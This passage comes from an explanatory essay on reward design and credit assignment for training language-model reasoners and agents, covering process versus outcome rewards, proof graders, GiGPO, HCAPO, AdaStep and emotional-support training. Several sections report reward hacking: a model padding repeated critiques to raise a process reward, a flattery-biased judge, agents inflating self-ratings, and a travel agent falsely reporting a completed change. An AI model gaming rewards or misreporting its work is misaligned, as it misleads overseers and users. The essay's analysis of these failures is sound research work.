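| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
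| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Training on final answers produced almost as many right answers as imitation with far less human input, but its reasoning steps were much worse. The steps could also be improved without human step labels. In the last two rows, reinforcement learning used the same reward model that later chose the answer, and the reward model trained on final answers did as well as the one trained on step labels.

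This seems to be because the outcome reward model had learned to check steps. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad reasoning can more often lead to a highly rated result. The figures for flawed working are rough, because annotators checked only 200 problems per model and sometimes disagreed.

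Six months later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for step labels on MATH, a much harder set of problems. Labellers gave 800,000 labels to steps in 75,000 solutions, marking each step as positive, negative or neutral. They mostly saw solutions that the current reward model had rated highly despite a wrong answer, since those exposed the model's mistakes.

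The resulting reward model scored a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step was correct, so a solution with ten steps at 0.95 each would score about 0.60. Using this score to select among many attempts by a model based on GPT-4 gave the right answer on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it gave the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

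Those two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test with smaller ones. They used the large process reward model in place of human labellers to label the same solutions in different ways. Reward models trained on step labels did better than those trained on answer labels at every amount of data. But the study used reward models only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the solver, so it could not show whether step scores would stay reliable as a policy learned to exploit them.

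### Why DeepSeek gave up step scores

DeepSeek had tried scoring steps in 2024, but its reasoning model R1, released in January 2025, learned mathematics from rewards for the final answer. Fixed rules scored the answer and its format, and the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO used those scores to update the model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that accuracy on the hardest MATH problems rose from about 55% to 90% during training of R1-Zero, an early version that used only this method.

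*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the history of research projects, lists DeepSeek's reasons for abandoning process rewards. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning, and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. DeepSeek found that using a model as the judge "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that developers must keep retraining the judge. These reasons come from early experiments in one project, so "inevitably" is too strong, but other researchers have had similar trouble. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to divide reasoning by sentence, line and explicit tags, and to score the pieces using a judge, fixed rules or the model's own uncertainty. None of these designs helped at any of three model sizes, and a scheme that seemed plausible for linear algebra did not suit logical inference.

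Outcome rewards remain the usual choice for reasoning in 2026. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of work up to July, describes a growing reliance on them. GRPO gives equal credit to every token in an attempt, which Zhang calls a crude approximation that still works for shorter attempts. R1 writes about 23,000 tokens on a typical problem from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and all of them share one score.

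Research on step scores continues, but several recent methods still give priority to checking the answer. *VeriGate* (2026) aims to add step scores to GRPO without losing the reliability of checked answers. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a method for code that rewards good reasoning only if the program is correct.

### Three ways to score a step

Human labels are the most direct source, but they are expensive and depend on how the labeller defines a mistake. Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first step that was incorrect or that the solver would have to undo to reach the right answer. They discarded about 20% of the labels because annotators disagreed too often or found the problem ambiguous. Lightman and colleagues used the neutral label for steps that were valid but unhelpful or subtly misleading, which let them decide later how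 to treat those steps.

Another approach is to stop a solution after a given step, have a model finish it many times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) uses that percentage as the step's score. This needs an answer key and a lot of computing, but no labellers. If the true chance of success is 0.5, an estimate from eight continuations is typically off by about 0.18, and the difference between two such estimates by about 0.25. A step that improved the chance by 0.2 could easily look harmful. Reducing the typical error in the difference to 0.05 would take 200 continuations from each point, or about 4,000 for a solution with 20 steps.

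Even a perfect estimate measures the chance of success, not the correctness of the step. A strong model may recover from a mistake, so a wrong step can leave the chance of success high. A correct step can lower it by starting a method that the model usually fails to finish. *AutoPSV* (2024) avoids generating continuations by training a model to predict success from a partial solution, then looks for steps where the prediction drops. This replaces sampling noise with prediction errors.

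The easiest way to score steps is to have a model judge them. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) had Google's Gemini 3 Pro mark each step as valid or invalid, given the problem and the correct answer, and trained a smaller model to copy its marks. As *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out, a learned judge of steps reintroduces the weakness that checking answers with a program removed. Judges can also fail on unfamiliar material. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing process reward models typically did poorly on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

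*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the effect that Uesato and colleagues noticed. Its judge marks every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right, but training rewards only the prediction. Checking the steps carefully improves that prediction, so the judge learns to do it. A 4-billion-parameter judge did well on an error-finding test after training on only 3,200 solutions, none with step labels.

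### Paying for progress

Suppose a model starts with a 0.3 chance of solving a problem, and the chance is 0.5 after its first step, 0.2 after its second and 0.9 after its third. The table compares rewarding each step by the change in that chance with giving a reward of 1 to every step that looks right.

| Step | Chance of success afterwards | Reward for the change | Reward for looking right |
|---|---|---|---|
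| 1 | 0.5 | +0.2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.9 | +0.7 | 1 |
| Total | | +0.6 | 2 |

An outcome reward under GRPO would give all three steps the same credit. Rewarding the change would penalize the second step and give most of the credit to the third, which rescued the solution. Labels that stop at the first mistake, like those of Lightman and colleagues, would give the third step no credit.

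Now suppose the model adds ten lines that restate the question. They are all true and leave the chance at 0.9, so the reward for change is zero for these lines. The reward for looking right rises from 2 to 12. Rewarding the share of correct steps, as *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) does, removes the direct incentive to write more, but padding still raises the reward, from 2/3 to 12/13. Under the reward for change, making a deliberate mistake and then correcting it does not help either, because the loss and the gain cancel.

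*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model that learned to pad its critiques. The model's training included a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model repeated identical criticisms, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. In response, the researchers told the judge to check for repetition first.

The changes add up to the final chance minus the initial one, just as the potential-based rewards for the bicycle did. If the real result replaces the last estimate, a correct solution earns 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 in total and a wrong one earns −0.3, however long the working is. Errors in the intermediate estimates move credit between steps but cannot change the total. This protection works only if the algorithm counts later rewards when it assigns credit to a step. An algorithm that uses only each step's own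 reward could still reinforce a sentence that made a poor solution seem promising.

Rewarding each step for the chance of success, rather than the change in that chance, is a mistake even when the model can't pad its solution with extra steps. Suppose the chances after each step are 0.5, 0.5 and 1.0 on one three-step route, and 0.8 throughout on another. The second route gets more total reward, 2.4 to 2.0, although the first always succeeds. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that if one fixed policy supplies the estimates, rewarding the change keeps the same best policy as rewarding the outcome, while rewarding the chance of success can make a much worse policy look best.

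### What a total reveals about its parts

The main theorem of Jia and colleagues concerns how much a learner loses by seeing only the total score of each attempt, and the loss may be surprisingly small. In an invented example, an attempt has two steps, with two options at each.

| First step | Total if C follows | Total if D follows |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 |
| B | 4 | 6 |

Nobody scored the steps, but the totals imply that D is worth 2 more than C and B is worth 1 more than A. They do not determine how much of the 6 belongs to each step, but no decision depends on that. The method in the theorem similarly finds the step rewards whose sums best match the recorded totals, then passes them to an algorithm designed for step rewards.

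The theorem assumes a fixed set of past attempts, and a true reward that is among those the learner considers and depends only on the current state and action. The data must also cover the relevant behaviour. Let C be the largest ratio between how often a policy under consideration would take an action in some state and how often the data contain it. With n attempts of H steps each, the error in estimating a policy's value is at most proportional to

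H^(3/2) × √(C/n)

apart from a factor for the number of possible reward functions. Attempts twice as long may therefore need eight times as much data. That is a real cost, but it does not grow exponentially with length.

Researchers had feared exponential growth because they expected that the data would have to include every full sequence of actions. Suppose each of 20 steps offers two options, earlier choices do not affect later situations, and the data come from random choices. Any particular sequence appears about once in a million attempts, but each option at each step appears in half the attempts, so C is only 2.

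For language models, this assumption is a serious limitation. If the state is all the text so far, two solutions share a state only if their wording up to that point is identical. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this when discussing a related training method, noting that coverage of single steps is then as demanding as coverage of whole sequences. The guarantee is more useful for a robot that can reach the same position by many routes. It would apply to written reasoning if the learner could recognize when two differently worded solutions had reached the same point.

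The same three researchers, working with Fan Chen, reached a less encouraging result for learners that must collect their own data. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-step problem in which the total reward gives almost no information about the individual steps. The learner first picks one of many directions in a d-dimensional space, one of which is a hidden target. The first reward rises as the chosen direction gets closer to the target, and the second falls by the same amount, so the total is the same for every direction except the target, which earns a bonus.

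| Similarity to the target | First reward | Second reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 (the target) | 0.78 | 0 | 0.78 |

These are averages, and individual scores vary randomly. If a learner sees both rewards, they indicate whether it is getting closer, and the number of attempts it needs grows roughly as d². If it sees only the total, every wrong direction gives the same average, so it has to try directions one by one. The number of directions grows exponentially with d, and the construction allows more than 600 million of them in 100 dimensions.

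The two results are consistent because this problem violates the coverage condition. Each direction leads to its own state, so data from random choices would contain the target only once in 600 million attempts, and C would be 600 million. The bound from Jia and colleagues would then also require an enormous dataset. Chen and colleagues also prove that when some modest mixture of behaviour covers everything that matters, learning from totals takes only about H times as many attempts as learning from step rewards, ignoring minor factors.

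An algorithm that learns from totals can still settle on the worse option. Chen and colleagues give an example in which the better of two options has a total of 0.40 and the worse one 0.39. A learner that first estimates the step rewards may settle on an estimate that matches the 0.39 it has observed for the worse option but wrongly predicts 0.38 for the better one. It then never tries the better option, so it never discovers the error. Chen and colleagues' own algorithm avoids this by choosing the reward estimate and the plan together, favouring combinations that predict high totals.

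This may help explain why answer checking worked for R1. A model that solves a problem once in ten attempts produces the behaviour that training needs to reinforce. If it never solves the problem, every attempt scores zero, but step scores could still guide training. Jia and colleagues suggest that any observed advantage of step data probably comes from weak algorithms rather than a lack of information in the outcomes. This counts against the claim that rewards are the bottleneck, but only for problems the model sometimes solves.

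### Training a grader for proofs

A proof has no final answer to match, since the problem usually states the conclusion and the solver has to justify it. Models trained on final answers often write invalid proofs and then accept them as valid. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) therefore trained a model to grade proofs and used its grades as the reward for a second model that writes them.

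DeepSeekMath-V2 trains a model to grade proofs. The training data came from 17,503 competition problems. A model wrote proofs for them, and mathematicians scored a sample. A complete and rigorous proof earned 1, a sound one with small gaps earned 0.5, and a fatally flawed one earned 0. The grader was then trained with GRPO on these examples to list the faults in each proof and give a score. Its reward was 1 minus the absolute difference between its score and the mathematicians' score.

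Under this reward, a grader could earn full marks for correctly giving a bad proof 0, even if it invented the faults it reported. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a meta-verifier, a model trained on mathematicians' ratings of gradings, to check whether the reported faults existed and justified the score. They multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average quality of the gradings, as measured by the meta-verifier itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the proof scores.

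The proof writer had to grade its own work as well. Its reward was

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its self-analysis

where accuracy is again 1 minus the distance, this time from the grader's score. The table assumes that the self-analysis gets full marks for quality.

| Grader's score | Writer's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
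| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Admitting a fault always pays better than hiding it, and fixing it pays better still.

As the writer improved, its errors became harder to find, so the grader needed new training examples. Shao and colleagues had the grader examine each new proof many times, and had the meta-verifier check any faults it reported. A proof received a low score if the meta-verifier upheld enough of the gradings that gave it that score, and a 1 if the meta-verifier upheld none of the reported faults. They discarded unclear cases or sent them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this process replaced human labelling entirely. It relies on the fact that confirming a reported flaw is easier than finding one, as Wentworth's critics pointed out.

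Mathematicians marked the final competition proofs, so these results do not depend on the grader's scores. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition in which the best human score was 90. This took a large search that started with 64 proofs per problem, graded each 64 times and refined the best for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues did not train a comparison proof-writing model with the simpler grader, so the results do not show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

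A learned grader could therefore support strong training on a task with no answer key. Building the reward took more work than checking final answers because it required two sets of expert ratings, a second judge and repeated retraining. Mathematicians agree about proofs far more than readers agree about stories, so the same method may not work as well for prose.

### Proofs that a program can check

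Lean, a programming language for writing proofs, removes the need for a learned grader. Its checker accepts a proof only if every inference follows from axioms, definitions or results already proved. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* gives a small example in this style, a proof that A implies (B implies A). The proof assumes A, then assumes B, repeats A from the first assumption and concludes that B implies A. A program can check each line by a fixed rule, and the check would fail at any line that relied on an assumption the proof had not made.

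A developer can use the checker's verdict on the whole proof as an outcome reward, which padding and persuasive wording can't raise. The checker can also locate faulty steps without a human or a judge. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses such step labels to train a judge that reads proofs in ordinary language, where most mathematics is written. These labels cost less than experts' labels and are more reliable than another model's. But the judge trained on them is still a learned model, and a policy could learn to exploit its mistakes.

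Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means the same as the original problem. A faulty translation might assume that a number is both positive and negative. Any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so Lean would accept a proof of the faulty statement that had no bearing on the original problem. Someone still has to check the translation, but only once for each problem, however many proofs the model attempts.

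## Agents that act over many steps: dividing credit for one final score

A language model works as an agent when it takes a series of actions, such as clicking links or running searches, and sees the result of each before choosing the next. Many agent tasks have a clear end. For example, a program can check whether a shopping agent bought the right item, but the final score does not show which clicks deserve the credit.

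### Twenty steps and one mistake

Suppose an agent attempts a shopping task four times. Three attempts succeed and score 1. The fourth takes 20 steps and scores 0 because the agent picks the wrong product at step 7, although the other 19 steps are sensible. The average score is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so GRPO gives the failed attempt an advantage of −1.73. All 20 steps receive this advantage, so training discourages the 19 sensible actions as strongly as the wrong one.

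Averaging over many attempts corrects some of this, but it takes far more attempts when each step matters less, as is usually the case in longer tasks. Suppose the agent succeeds about half the time, and a good choice at one step raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points. It takes about 200 attempts with each choice for the difference in average score to reach twice its typical random error. If the good choice adds only 2 points, it takes about 5,000 attempts with each.

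Agents also succeed less often on longer tasks. An agent with an independent 5% chance of a fatal mistake at each step completes 36% of 20-step tasks but only 0.6% of 100-step tasks. If it attempts a 100-step task in groups of eight, every attempt will score 0 in about 95% of the groups, leaving no credit to divide among the steps.

According to Zhang, attempts at the most common research benchmarks take 5 to 20 turns, while fixing a fault in SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, can take more than 100. In mathematics, researchers estimate the value of a step by restarting from it many times. This is harder with an agent, because a web page may have changed and resetting a software environment can take minutes. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from attempts the agent has already made.

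### Comparing actions taken from the same state

Several attempts at one task often pass through the same situation. Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Lang Feng and colleagues introduced in 2025, finds steps at which the agent saw exactly the same text and compares what happened next. As *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the calculation, each step's return is the final score, discounted by the number of steps still to come. GiGPO subtracts the matching steps' average return from this value and divides the result by the standard deviation of their returns.

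Suppose four attempts reach the same product page, and each later step reduces the return by 5%. Two attempts choose the right size and succeed two and four steps later, so their returns are 0.90 and 0.81. The other two choose the wrong size and fail. The local advantages are 1.10 and 0.90 for the right choices and −1.00 for each wrong one. GiGPO adds each local advantage to the advantage of the whole attempt. It compares an attempt that has already made a mistake with others that reached the same state, so the attempt can still earn credit for a good recovery.

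The usual tests are ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-only simulation, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes the original results for a 7-billion-parameter model, where GiGPO raised success from GRPO's 77.6% to 90.8% on ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 75.2% on WebShop. When Wang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model, GiGPO raised success on WebShop from 38.8% to 64.6% but left success on ALFWorld unchanged at 71.1%.

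An agent can see identical text in different situations. At a sink, for example, it may see the same apple, egg and lettuce whether or not it has already cooled the pot it is carrying. A later method, HGPO, therefore also uses the agent's recent history to group steps.

Open-ended search has the opposite problem, since two attempts rarely use exactly the same query. *Self-Credit* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) treats two searches as similar if they retrieve many of the same documents. The agent periodically summarizes its work and cites the earlier steps that supplied important evidence. Cited steps in successful attempts get extra credit, and they get more if at least two successful attempts and no failed ones cite a similar step. They lose the extra credit if a failed attempt also cites a similar step. Without this comparison, the agent could get extra credit by citing every step.

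The researchers tested the method on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard search questions with known answers. An 8-billion-parameter model trained with the method scored 8.5 points higher than the same model trained with the best rival method. The test has only 83 questions, so the difference is about seven answers.

### Judging steps in hindsight

Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe a method that needs no matching states. HCAPO, published in March 2026, asks how much more likely an action looks once the outcome is known:

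hindsight ratio = probability of the action given the outcome ÷ its original probability

If an action had a probability of 0.2 beforehand and 0.4 given that the attempt succeeded, its ratio is 2, so it gets double credit.

HCAPO puts the successful result into the model's prompt and measures the probability the model then assigns to each action it took. It divides each probability by the average for the whole attempt, which stands in for the action's original probability. If three actions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the average is 0.6 and the ratios are 1.5, 1 and 0.5. HCAPO multiplies the discounted final reward by each action's ratio, compares the result with those of other attempts, and adds this comparison to the GRPO advantage.

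This shortcut weakens the argument for the method. The original ratio compares one action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. The practical version compares different actions with one another, so a routine action that is always easy to predict may get a high ratio even if it contributed nothing. HCAPO also cannot find the wrong product choice in the 20-step failure, because the final reward is 0 and multiplying 0 by any ratio gives 0. It can only divide credit among the steps of successful attempts, so the agent has to learn from those what to do at step 7.

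With the 7-billion-parameter model, HCAPO succeeded on 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks and 73.8% of WebShop tasks, far better than GRPO but about the same as GiGPO. Tan and colleagues list 72.8% for GiGPO on WebShop, but the 75.2% quoted above would put GiGPO ahead. They also report that HCAPO averaged 48.3% on seven question-answering tests, compared with 47.2% for GiGPO, although HCAPO's scores in their table average only 47.3%.

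HCAPO shortened the agent's attempts on WebShop to about 5.8 steps, while GRPO's stayed at about 7.8. The hindsight calculation took only 8.3% of training time because the model scored existing text rather than writing new text.

### Deciding how far to trust a comparison

Same-state comparisons can mislead because a step's return also depends on everything the agent does afterwards. Wang and colleagues give an example from WebShop in which two attempts reach the same page and correctly choose the "three meat" flavour of a snack. One finishes in 8 steps, while the other goes back to the search results and finishes in 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of 3.33 in the short attempt and −1.51 in the long one.

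AdaStep, published in October 2026, multiplies each local advantage by a weight that depends on how much of the variation in returns comes from the choice of action:

weight = variance between actions ÷ (variance between actions + variance within actions)

Suppose the agent chooses equally often between two actions with average returns of 0.7 and 0.3. Each is 0.2 from the overall average, so the variance between actions is 0.2² = 0.04. After the same action, returns typically vary by 0.4, so the variance within actions is 0.4² = 0.16. The weight is

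0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.2

A local advantage of 1 then adds only 0.2 to the advantage of the whole attempt. If returns after the same action varied by only 0.1, the weight would be 0.04 ÷ 0.05 = 0.8. Wang and colleagues prove that this weight minimizes the average squared error of the local advantage, assuming the matching steps are independent samples. In the snack example, AdaStep changed the two advantages to 1.07 and 0.35, so the correct click earned credit both times.

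The calculation needs at least two different actions from the same state, and at least two attempts with each. Many groups of matching steps do not meet this condition, so the researchers tested three default weights for those groups. The table gives success rates for a 7-billion-parameter model.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 80.5% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 92.7% | 77.6% |
| AdaStep, default weight 0 | 92.2% | 80.1% |
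| AdaStep, average weight as default | 96.1% | 77.0% |
| AdaStep, default weight 1 | 97.7% | 82.4% |

Wang and colleagues adopted the default of 1, which treats a comparison as fully reliable when there is too little evidence to assess it. This choice made a difference of more than five points on each benchmark, slightly more than AdaStep's advantage over GiGPO. The formula may therefore contribute less to the improvement than the headline result suggests. It adds only about 1% to the time GiGPO spends calculating credit.

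### The same score, divided differently

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment* provides the clearest test of how much the division matters. Its method also varies the weight of local credit from step to step, increasing it when the model gave its own response an unusually low probability. The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld and changed only how training divided the final score.

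| How training divided the score | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Whole-attempt advantage only | 85.9% |
| Same-state advantage only | 84.6% |
| Best fixed mixture of the two | 93.1% |
| Mixture that varies by step | 96.9% |
| The same varying weights, shuffled among the steps | 88.5% |

The drop after shuffling suggests that it matters which steps get the larger weights. These figures come from one training run for the main method, at the checkpoint with the best validation score, so small differences may be luck. Settings also matter a great deal. The whole-attempt advantage reached 85.9% here, while the published GRPO result for a model of this size is 72.8%.

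Even so, the evidence counts against the simple claim that the reward is harder than the reinforcement learning. Every row used the same definition of success, and a better algorithm added 11 points. Wu and colleagues compared four rewards for travel planning, and the choice of reward changed their largest model's score by less than six points.

People can sometimes leave the division of credit to the algorithm. In WebShop, the algorithms estimated what each click was worth from the final scores, and the same calculation worked for household tasks. A defender of the claim could reply that dividing credit is part of designing the reward. Zhang takes this view, describing credit assignment as an integral part of reward engineering. The reply is weaker if the claim is about what people have to specify, because nobody had to decide the value of each click.

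These benchmarks make dividing credit easier than it would be elsewhere. ALFWorld and WebShop both supply a reliable final score, and their short text descriptions often repeat exactly, which same-state comparison requires. Attempts are capped at 50 steps in ALFWorld and usually at 15 in WebShop. Wang and colleagues also tested AdaStep on ScienceWorld, a simulation of school science experiments that also supplies the score. They acknowledge that AdaStep does not yet extend to settings where states cannot be matched directly.

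### Emotional support, with no answer to check

A conversation with someone in distress has no final answer, and the value of a reply may appear only several turns later. In *MICA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained models for such conversations by having them talk to a user simulated by a large language model. A language-model judge tracked the user's needs to be understood, comforted and helped towards action. The user's state is a point in a space with one coordinate for each need, and at the origin all three needs are met.

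After each reply, the judge estimates how far the reply moved the user along each coordinate. The reward is the reduction in the distance to the origin. If the needs go from (0, 6, 8) to (0, 3, 4), the distance falls from 10 to 5 and the reward is 5. Zhang and colleagues found that this worked better than a reward based on the distance itself, which can give a poor reply a good score just because earlier replies helped.

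MICA links a reply to its later effects by adding up the rewards that follow it, multiplying each one by 0.95 for every turn of delay. The distances below are invented.

| Reply | Distance afterwards (10 at the start) | Immediate reward | Total with later rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 2 | 2 − 0.95 + 4.51 = 5.56 |
| 2 | 9 | −1 | −1 + 4.75 = 3.75 |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The second reply might be a painful question that upsets the user but leads to a breakthrough. Its immediate reward is negative, but its total reward is positive. The method would give it the same total even if the breakthrough had nothing to do with the question.

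Comparing attempts from the same state is meant to reduce this problem, but it fails here because the user's next message depends on what the model said, so conversations diverge after the first reply. MICA instead compares the reward totals of four conversations at the same turn number. It also compares each immediate reward with those from all turns of all four conversations, then averages the two resulting advantages.

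Comparing replies at the same turn is a rough substitute for comparing replies from the same state. At turn 5, one user may be in crisis and another nearly comforted. The second user has little room to improve, so even an excellent reply can earn only a small reward. A model can therefore look worse at turn 5 because it did well at turns 1 to 4.

The method still produced large gains on EMPA, a benchmark of 30 emotional-support cases. GRPO used the same judge's rewards but added them up over the whole conversation, so the last two columns differ in how training divided the credit.

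| Model | Untrained | GRPO | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 15.7 | 28.2 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 13.3 | 33.7 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 53.5 | 56.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 68.9 | 73.6 | 84.2 |

A better algorithm therefore helps even when a judge supplies the rewards, if the judge's score is the measure of success. EMPA uses a different language model as its user and judge, but the training environment was adapted from EMPA and defines empathy in the same way. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of long-running agents, warns against training on step scores that share the tests' assumptions about progress, as they do here. The largest model gained only 1.7 points on each of two other tests of emotional intelligence, and no distressed person took part in any of these tests.

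Replacing the training judge with either of two other language models changed the EMPA scores by less than three points, so the results do not depend on one judge's quirks. However, the three judges had the same instructions, so they could all make the same mistake about what comforts people. Judging was also slow, at 30 to 90 minutes per training step. Zhang and colleagues call the need for such detailed feedback a key limitation, because it is hard to obtain outside a simulation.

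### When the score is also wrong

Zhang's survey, first posted in April 2026, describes credit assignment under uncertain, learned rewards as "largely unsolved". MICA does not change that, because it shows only that an algorithm can divide a judge's score more usefully. If the score is wrong, dividing it better can do more harm.

Suppose a model gives three replies in a conversation. It listens well in the first, gives useful advice in the second, and flatters the user in the third, which does slight harm. The judge is biased toward flattery and overrates the third reply by 4 points.

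| Reply | True contribution | Judge's score, divided accurately | Judge's score, divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listening | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Advice | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Flattery | −1 | 3 | 2 |
| Total | 2 | 6 | 6 |

Dividing the credit accurately among the three replies makes training encourage flattery the most, because the flattering reply raised the score by fooling the judge. Equal division encourages all three replies to the same extent.

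Averaging over more attempts shrinks random mistakes in dividing credit, but not the judge's error. If a typical mistake in dividing credit is 3 points on one attempt, it is about 0.3 points on the average of 100, while the judge's 4-point error remains 4 points however many conversations it scores.

AdaStep's weight would not detect this error. If two opening replies are equally good but the judge adds 0.4 to the flattering one, their average scores differ by 0.4. The variance between actions is then 0.04, the same as if one reply were really 0.4 better. Reducing the random variation would raise the weight, which would increase the effect of the judge's bias on training.

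When the environment supplies a reliable final score, designers can limit the damage from unreliable step scores. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, had an agent rate its own progress before each action and gave it a reward of 0.1, 0 or −0.1 based on the rating. Twenty favourable ratings add up to 2, twice the reward for completing the task, so an agent could earn more by rating a failed attempt favourably than by succeeding. The researchers left these rewards out at first, phased them in once the agent had some experience, and phased them out before training ended, so the last stage used only the environment's score. On ALFWorld, a 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 96.9% of the time with this schedule, compared with 91.4% when it wrote the ratings but received no reward for them.

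Emotional support has no such score to fall back on. Zhang suggests giving less weight to credit when the reward model's score is uncertain. This would help with conversations that are hard for the model to rate, but not with flattery that it wrongly rates as comfort with high confidence.

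## Computer use and running a business: when a checkable outcome is not enough

Unlike a comforting conversation, an online order leaves a record that a program can check. If rewards were the main obstacle, AI should have learned to use websites and office software about as fast as it learned to write code. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that progress was much slower, and that an underrated reason was that practice was hard to provide. This is the strongest argument against the claim that rewards are the main obstacle.

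### Practice that can be repeated

To train a model to code, a developer can give a thousand copies of it the same software project with one feature missing. Each copy works in its own identical container, which the developer can reset after a failure. A thousand agents cannot practise the same purchase on Amazon, because the company would detect the bots and block them. Patel calls the property that Amazon lacks "grindability", meaning that many attempts can run in parallel against a simulator that always starts and behaves the same way.

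Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, listed similar conditions in 2025. In his account, an AI can practise a task if the environment is resettable, efficient and rewardable. The table applies these conditions to four cases.

| Condition | Coding exercise | Live shopping site | Copy of the site | Real business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resettable: a new attempt can start afresh | Yes | No; orders and stock change | Yes | No |
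| Efficient: the developer can afford many attempts | Yes | No; the site blocks bots | Yes | No; each attempt takes years |
| Rewardable: an automatic process scores each attempt | Yes, with tests | In part, from what the screen shows | Yes, from the database | In part, from profit |

Only the last row concerns the reward. Wei's verifier's law is about how easily someone can check a solution, so it leaves out whether the learner can try again.

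Models need this repetition because they learn so little from each attempt. Patel estimates that they learn about a millionth as efficiently as a person during training. One of his examples is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests edits to programmers and learns from which suggestions they accept. Collecting the reward takes no extra work, but the tool learns a single objective from more than 400 million requests a day. A person can learn a shop's checkout page in one visit. If a model could do the same, the live site would provide enough practice, so the shortage of practice is partly a weakness of the learning algorithm.

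Patel gives other reasons for slow progress. Models see little good visual data in pre-training, and an hour of video takes up about a million tokens. In an earlier essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, Patel wrote that an agent might work for two hours before anyone could tell whether it had succeeded. He gave even odds that by 2028 an AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish, including chasing invoices by email. Mowshowitz expected it sooner and replied that almost all such work breaks into short subtasks with easy checks, such as clicking the right button or finding a receipt. Checking each subtask would shorten the wait for a reward, but someone would have to choose the subtasks and write the checks.

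Checking computer use is also harder than Patel suggests. *VeriCUA* (2026), which studies rewards for agents that operate a screen, points out that programs for checking the result need separate logic for each task, and that recorded screens may not show what happened. Microsoft gives the example of an AI travel agent asked to add a quiet-room preference to a hotel booking. The agent looks up the reservation and reports that it has added the request, but the field in the booking is still empty.

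Only the company that runs a live website can inspect its database, but a developer who builds a copy of the site can read the copy's database directly. The copy makes the task both repeatable and easier to check, so we cannot tell from slow progress on live sites whether the problem was repeating the task or checking the outcome.

Patel said that building such copies took too much labour to scale, but he expected rapid progress once AI could write them. That work has begun, and *VeriCUA* cites systems that automatically generate resettable tasks and the programs that check them. Computer use may therefore be a temporary example of his argument, as he acknowledges. The argument is stronger for work that nobody can copy.

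### A simulated office

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft built ThinkingBox, which simulates the computer systems of a retailer, a hotel group, a car insurer, a bank's IT desk and a consulting firm's support desk. The agent changes records through software tools instead of operating a screen, so its scores do not measure progress on the visual side of computer use.

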